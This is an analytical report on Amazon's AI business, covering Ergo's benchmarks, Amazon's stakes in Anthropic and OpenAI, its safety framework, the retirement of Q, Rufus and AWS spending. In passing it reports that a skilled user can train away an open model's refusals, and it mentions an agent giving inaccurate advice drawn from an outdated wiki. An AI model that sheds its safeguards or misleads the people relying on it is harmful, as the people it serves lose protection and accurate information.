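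Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work, ended that pause when it came out on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. Amazon (2026) compares it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and with the leading closed models. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
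|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private programming tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE (public programming test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public science test) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 67.9 | 61.2 |

Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the private tests more objective because it kept their data out of Ergo's training. That is an advantage, since a model's training data may include public tests. But the private tests' tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so they may suit a model that Amazon designed.

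DeSantis said Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest closed models. He argued that customers wanted a competitive open model from an American company they trusted, because they were worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply. Ergo's narrow loss to Kimi may not matter much to those customers. Ergo is a far more credible product than Titan, though anyone who wants the most capable model on Bedrock will still choose one from Anthropic or OpenAI.

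### Seller, investor, supplier and rival

Amazon also owns part of both companies. It held 14.6% of Anthropic when the company went public on 19 November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon had invested about $18 billion, and its stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price. The shares carry no voting rights. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all.

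More recently, in February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion first and the other $35 billion when certain conditions were met (OpenAI, 2026). According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, Amazon would also make the second payment if OpenAI went public before 2029, but the payment would be cancelled if the companies' cloud partnership ended. At the $730 billion valuation reported for that funding round, the first payment would buy roughly 2% of the company.

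Amazon therefore rents computers to Anthropic and OpenAI, takes a fee when it resells their models, gains when their shares rise and sells competing models. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" at the same time, that they can see its prices, and that they might put their own computing needs first. Anthropic has good reason to worry, because sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

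The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. Its staff reported a year later that the deals could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information, make it costlier for AI developers to change provider, and affect other firms' access to computing and skilled staff. The report did not accuse Amazon of breaking the law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when the inquiry began, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

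Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024. It decided that the deal fell outside its merger powers because Anthropic's British turnover was too low and the companies' combined market share was too small. It therefore did not rule on whether the partnership harmed competition.

Amazon answered that it had no seat on Anthropic's board, that Anthropic was free to use other clouds, and that the investment had increased competition by helping a new company grow. Anthropic's contracts support the second point. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and about $121 billion to Google, Amazon's rival, over a little more than seven.

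The new routing feature may prove a better test of Amazon's neutrality because Amazon's software chooses the model. It can send work to Ergo, or to whichever partner's model earns Amazon the most, whereas Amazon has little influence when customers choose a model by name. Nobody has shown that the software favors certain models this way, and the feature is still in limited preview, but customers would be wise to ask how it chooses.

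### Who is responsible for harm?

Jassy says little about safety in the letter. He mentions Guardrails as a way "to safeguard what questions applications will answer", and near the end he devotes a paragraph in brackets to data security. He writes that customers' models contain some of their most sensitive data, and that AWS and its partners have the best security record in the world. Both passages are about protecting the customer. He doesn't discuss criminals using AI, systems that escape human control, lost jobs or regulation. Guardrails was still in preview when the letter appeared, and AWS made it generally available twelve days later.

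The omission fits the 2003 planning document, in which AWS declined to restrict primitives "to guard against developers hurting themselves". That rule is sensible for storage, because a developer who deletes the wrong files mostly bears the loss and will be more careful next time, but with a language model the person harmed is often someone other than the developer.

A Canadian tribunal dealt with a small example two months before the letter. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay. On that reasoning, the clothing retailer would have to answer for its assistant's mistakes about returns, whichever company supplied the model. That seems fair for an accidental error, because the retailer knows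 its own policy and can test the assistant before shoppers use it.

The rule works badly for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster who wants convincing messages has no reason to switch on Guardrails. The main defences are then the model's training to refuse harmful requests and AWS's controls. AWS has an acceptable-use policy and runs automated checks for abuse on Bedrock, so it constrains developers more than the 2003 document suggests. Jassy could have told shareholders about these controls, but his letter doesn't mention them.

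Ergo shifts more of the responsibility to users. AWS says customers who download or fine-tune it must evaluate and safeguard their own deployments. AWS cannot monitor a copy running on somebody else's machines, and a skilled user can train away a model's refusals. At the same December event, AWS previewed Greenlight, which turns rules that a company writes in ordinary language into strict limits on what an agent may do. The idea is promising for companies that want to behave well, but it also leaves the choice of rules to the customer.

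Jassy tells shareholders that the benefits of AI to society "will astound us all", and says nothing about possible harm. In his defence, shareholders read the letter to learn how the company will make money, and they would learn little from a list of model tests. Amazon had also joined other AI companies in July 2023 in making voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release. But the defence is weaker because Jassy went beyond business to discuss AI's benefits to society, and because misuse and regulation can also cost shareholders money.

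In February 2025, Amazon published a much more specific commitment, its Frontier Model Safety Framework. The framework sets thresholds for three dangerous abilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Amazon promises to test its most capable models for these abilities and not to release any model that crosses a threshold unless adequate safeguards are in place. It later tested Nova Premier, then its most capable model, and concluded that it was safe to release.

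Amazon sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results itself. The framework covers only Amazon's own models. Claude and GPT models on Bedrock come under Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, so customers who use them rely on those companies' judgement as well as Amazon's.

### Bedrock and the 2003 definition

The plain call to a model, which takes in text and returns text, is the part of Bedrock that best fits the definition of a primitive. The developer decides what to do with the result. Knowledge Bases, Guardrails and Agents do different jobs, so under the 2003 rule Amazon should offer them separately. It has partly done so, for example by letting customers apply Guardrails to models that run outside Bedrock since July 2024. Managed Agents is much closer to the ready-made solution that the rule was meant to avoid, because it combines OpenAI's models with the software, computing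 and access controls needed to run them.

Even a plain model call is less dependable than S3, because AWS regularly withdraws old models from Bedrock. A company using one then has to switch to a newer model and retest its application, even if the old model was working well.

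## The top layer: Amazon Q, Rufus and the applications built by others

In the April 2024 letter, Jassy called Amazon Q "the most capable work assistant available today" and said its coding assistant was the most capable too. He also named Rufus, a new assistant for shoppers on Amazon's site, and promised a "more intelligent and capable Alexa", the voice assistant in Amazon's speakers.

AWS soon split Q into two products, Q Developer for programming and Q Business for questions about a company's own files. Q Business worked much like Bedrock's Knowledge Bases, drawing on the email, chat and document stores the company had connected. According to AWS, 3,300 employees at the software firm Smartsheet could ask Q questions in any channel of Slack, a workplace chat program. Previously they had to search help pages, training courses and hundreds of Slack channels.

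### Was Q the most capable?

Q was still in preview when Jassy's letter came out, and AWS released it fully on 30 April 2024. Campus Technology's *Amazon Rolls Out 'Q' Enterprise AI Assistant* (2024) quotes AWS's claim that Q Business beat "all published results for other assistants" on three sets of test questions, covering general knowledge, finance and technology. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out any assistant without published results on those sets, and AWS used only samples of the finance and technology questions. The questions also came from public collections, whereas a company buys Q to search its own disorganized files.

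Three days after Amazon launched the Q preview in November 2023, some of its employees warned that Q was producing "severe hallucinations", or confident false statements, and revealing confidential data, including the locations of AWS data centres. Their warnings appeared in leaked documents reported in Platformer's *Amazon’s Q has ‘severe hallucinations’ and leaks confidential data in public preview*. Amazon replied that it had identified no security issue, and later that Q "has not leaked confidential information". *Amazon Joins Chatbot Fray* reports that the company called the leak scenarios hypothetical. Platformer pointed out that all language models make such errors. Problems found three days after the preview launched are also weak evidence about the product Jassy praised the following April.

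The September 2024 complaints are more damaging because Q had by then been on sale for four months. AWS employees wrote in internal messages that Q lacked features its competitors had, and worried about losing customers to Microsoft's Copilot. One thought Q was fit only for "demos and very tightly controlled simple use cases". Amazon replied that it valued self-criticism and that Bayer, Smartsheet and National Australia Bank already used Q, according to Windows Central's *Leaked employee discussions demonstrate Amazon Q's lack of feature parity* (2024), but it did not address the comparison with Copilot.

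For one customer in ZenML's collection of case studies, Q Business summarised as many as eight pages together and returned the wrong policy, when the answer to an employee's question was often on a single page. Although the company had bought a finished application, it still had to do some building at the middle layer, using a model on Bedrock to produce extra labels for each page so that Q could search more accurately.

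Q was stronger at programming. In May 2024 its coding agent led the public ranking for SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, although it fixed only about one in seven. That August, Jassy wrote that Q had cut the time to upgrade an Amazon application to Java 17 from about 50 developer-days to a few hours. He put the total saving at 4,500 developer-years. The estimate depends on Amazon's own 50-day baseline, but the task suits AI because engineers can check the upgraded program against the old one.

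Outside analysts had seen the same difference when Amazon announced Q. Futurum Group's *Amazon Q* expected Q to strengthen AWS among developers but face a difficult market among business users. Aragon Research's *Generative AI Wars* judged that Amazon was behind Google and Microsoft, and that AWS was more of a platform than a seller of packaged applications. Jassy had a reasonable case for the coding assistant but nothing to justify "most capable" for the work assistant.

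### Kiro and Quick replace Q

AWS has since begun to retire both products. In October 2025 it launched Quick Suite, which answers questions as Q Business did but can also carry out tasks in other programs, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Quick Suite* (2025). AWS's *Amazon Q Business FAQs* carried a notice naming the product's successor but still described Q Business as "the most capable" assistant of its kind. AWS closed Q Business to new customers on 31 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS will add no new features.

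Kiro, a programming tool that works from a written specification of what the software should do, replaces most of Q Developer. AWS stopped accepting new Q Developer subscriptions on 15 May 2026 and will end support for existing ones on 30 April 2027, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*. Q remains available inside AWS's website and in chat programs. Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer* notes that AWS now sends customers to a separate product, Transform, for Java upgrades.

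Not all of Amazon's engineers wanted to use Kiro. In November 2025 managers made it the company's recommended coding tool, in a memo reported by The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). According to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, about 1,500 employees then backed the adoption of Anthropic's rival tool, Claude Code, in an internal discussion. Some complained that they had to sell Claude Code to AWS customers but could not use it for their own production work. Amazon said about 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro. In May 2026 it gave in and allowed both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. Kiro runs on Anthropic's models, so the engineers probably objected to the software Amazon had built around those models.

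Amazon has also had trouble with AI advice based on old documents. In March 2026, responding to reports that linked AI tools to outages of its shopping site, it said that only one incident involved AI, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (Fortune, 2026). Better models reduce such errors, but the company still has to keep its documents up to date.

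### Rufus and the late Alexa

Amazon launched Rufus in February 2024 for a small group of American app users and opened it to all US customers that July. Shoppers could ask what to look for in running shoes, or whether a particular jacket was machine-washable. Rufus answered from product listings, customer reviews and information on the web.

Among early reviewers, TechCrunch's tester found Rufus neither bad nor great in March 2024, and Shira Ovide of the Washington Post was harsher. In 2025 Emma Harvey, Rene Kizilcec and Allison Koenecke, researchers at Cornell University, tested it more systematically by asking the same questions in several dialects of English. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in dialects other than standard American English. When they left out the verb and asked "this jacket machine washable?", it often failed to answer properly or suggested unrelated products. Many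 of Amazon's customers write that way, so this is a serious fault.

On the October 2025 earnings call, Jassy said that 250 million customers had used Rufus that year, that shoppers who used it were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and that it was on course to add more than $10 billion a year in sales. That would be about 1.4% of Amazon's 2025 revenue.

The 60% figure doesn't show that Rufus persuades anyone to buy. Suppose that serious shoppers buy 22% of the time and casual browsers 4%. If a third of non-users are serious, 10% of all non-users will buy. If two thirds of Rufus users are serious, 16% of all users will buy. Rufus users are then 60% more likely to buy, even though Rufus has had no effect, because people close to a purchase ask more questions.

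Amazon reportedly based the $10 billion figure on purchases that shoppers made up to seven days after using Rufus. Jassy called these sales "incremental", which implies that Amazon subtracted what people would have bought anyway, but it hasn't published the method. The most convincing evidence would be an experiment that offered Rufus to some shoppers at random and compared their spending with everyone else's.

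By October 2026 Amazon was reporting its shopping-assistant figures under the Alexa name. According to Millward, more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the previous twelve months, and interactions had risen nearly sixfold in a year. The customer count includes people who tried it once, so the growth in interactions is better evidence that shoppers find it useful.

The improved Alexa that Jassy promised was late. Amazon demonstrated it in September 2023, but the half a billion devices already sold still didn't have it the following June. In interviews with Fortune (2024), more than a dozen former employees blamed the delay on a dysfunctional organisation and technical problems. Amazon announced the new version, Alexa+, in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States a year later. Alexa+ uses models from Bedrock, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's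 Claude, so Amazon's consumer business was building on AWS components, as Jassy had said it would.

### Who builds the applications?

Jassy predicted that other companies would build the "vast majority" of applications, but didn't specify whether he was counting products, users or revenue. By number of products, the prediction is almost certainly right, and it was never very risky, because any company with a programmer can write software that calls a model. But a few products have most of the users, and AI labs make some of the largest. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on Microsoft's cloud, had more than 900 million weekly users by April 2026, according to Jassy's letter of that month.

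Tens of thousands of customers use AgentCore, Bedrock's service for running agents, and they deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter of 2026 as in the previous three quarters combined, according to Millward. Inference brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue, which suggests that customers are running finished models as well as training new ones. Amazon also lists new agreements with Salesforce, Stripe, Zoom and the coding-agent company Cognition. But large companies often use several clouds, so these agreements don't show where most of their AI applications run.

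Amazon's interests can conflict with those of outside builders. Amazon sells computing to Meta, which is on the same list of new AWS agreements, but in September 2026 it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its online store. Muse can shop on a person's behalf, so that person never sees the advertisements that bring Amazon much of its profit (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

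### AWS's growth and the barbell

AWS grew 13% in 2023, when many customers were trying to cut their cloud bills. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew 39.3% to $46.0 billion, about $13 billion more than a year earlier. Its rivals have been growing faster. In autumn 2025 AWS grew 20% while Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses grew 34% to 40%, according to Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*. A year later, CRN reported growth of 103% at Google Cloud. Jassy usually replies, correctly, that AWS is larger, so each percentage point of growth represents more money. But that doesn't show that AWS is winning as large a share of new AI work as it has of older cloud computing.

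AWS's AI revenue reached a run rate of more than $15 billion in early 2026 and more than $25 billion by October, about a seventh of the AWS total. Jassy argues that AI's effect is larger than this, because customers who run models on AWS also buy storage, databases and ordinary computing there. This is plausible, but Amazon doesn't publish enough data to show how much of that other spending AI caused.

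In February 2026 Jassy compared demand for AI to a barbell. At one end were the AI labs, which buy enormous amounts of computing, and a few hugely popular applications. At the other were ordinary companies using AI to save money, for example by automating customer service. The middle, where companies would build AI into the main software that runs their business, was still small, but Jassy expected it to become very large. For the clothing retailer, an assistant that answers questions about returns belongs at the cost-saving end, while a system that decides which coats to order and what to charge for them would belong in the middle. In October Jassy still thought companies were very early in using inference at scale.

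OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of AWS's future business. AWS's order backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, rose from $200 billion in autumn 2025 (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025) to $578 billion a year later (鲍). OpenAI has committed more than $100 billion and Anthropic at least $110 billion. If the backlog includes both amounts in full, they make up at least 36% of it and could account for more than half of the year's increase.

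Their share of current revenue is harder to work out. Anthropic's commitment averages about $11 billion a year over ten years, equal to 6% of AWS's total run rate but more than 40% of its AI run rate. Actual payments may be much lower at first and higher later. Amazon doesn't disclose what either lab pays now, so outsiders can say that AWS's AI business depends heavily on them but can't reliably estimate how much.

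Jassy also expects ordinary computing to keep moving to the cloud. He wrote in April 2024 that "more than 85%" of the world's spending on information technology was still outside the cloud, and in October 2026 he put the share at about 85%. AWS's run rate had roughly doubled in between, so a measured share would probably have fallen further. The figure seems to be a rough estimate and doesn't help much in judging how fast companies are moving. Jassy now expects the change to take 10 to 20 years.

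### Paying for the growth

Amazon expects about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly for AWS, compared with $128 billion in 2025. It plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. In the twelve months to September 2026, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, but its net spending on property and equipment was about $211 billion. Free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $42.4 billion, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published the results, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), although its sales outlook also disappointed investors.

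Jassy's defence, in his April 2026 letter, is that the faster a cloud business grows, the worse its cash flow looks, because AWS buys land, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. He says customers have already committed to a substantial part of the capacity that AWS is paying for in 2026. AWS is also very profitable by the usual accounting measure, with operating profit rising from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year.

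He expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to pass $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Two years of 40% growth would take its run rate from $184 billion to about $361 billion. After that, AWS would need three more years at 40% to reach $1 trillion in five years, but only about 14% a year to reach it in ten. The ten-year timeline is believable for a company that has just grown 39%, but the five-year one would need the AI boom to continue almost without a pause.

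The main argument against the spending is that chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Jassy says data centres last more than 30 years but chips only five or six. If AWS bought $100 billion of chips with a five-year life, it would have to earn $20 billion a year from them to cover their purchase price, before paying for electricity, buildings and staff. A fall in demand in the third year would be very costly.

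Demand could fall if the labs run short of money. Herrera reports that Anthropic must pay Amazon its $110 billion whether or not it uses the computers, but Anthropic can pay only if it has the money, and it has promised computing suppliers at least $389.9 billion in total. S&P Global (2025) found that investors also wondered whether ordinary companies would achieve the returns that technology firms advertised. The negative cash flow alone isn't alarming, given how AWS's costs work. The greater danger is that AWS builds for the labs at one end of the barbell, the labs falter, and the ordinary companies in the middle arrive too late to replace them.

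### Can a finished application be a primitive?

AWS tried to turn parts of Q into components. In *Amazon Q capabilities to support software providers*, it offered other software makers "composable generative AI features" to put into their own products. A search index that finds relevant passages in a company's files is a plausible primitive because it does one job and developers can use the results in many ways. The assistant built around it has its own screens, rules and way of working, which are much harder to reuse.

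Q also proved as short-lived as the models AWS withdraws from Bedrock. AWS closed Q Business to new customers 27 months after its full release. Customers who move to Quick must recreate their rules on blocked topics. AWS's *Amazon Q Business availability change* advises those who built Q into their own applications through its API to contact AWS Support to discuss "custom approaches". Amazon may well have been right to replace Q, since assistants have to change quickly as models improve, but such rapid change makes a finished assistant a poor foundation for somebody else's product.

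In April 2026 Jassy called Kiro, Transform and Quick "turnkey agents", meaning that customers can use them as they are. The term describes them better than "primitives" did, because a finished application is not itself a primitive, even if Amazon can assemble it from primitives and sell some of the parts separately.
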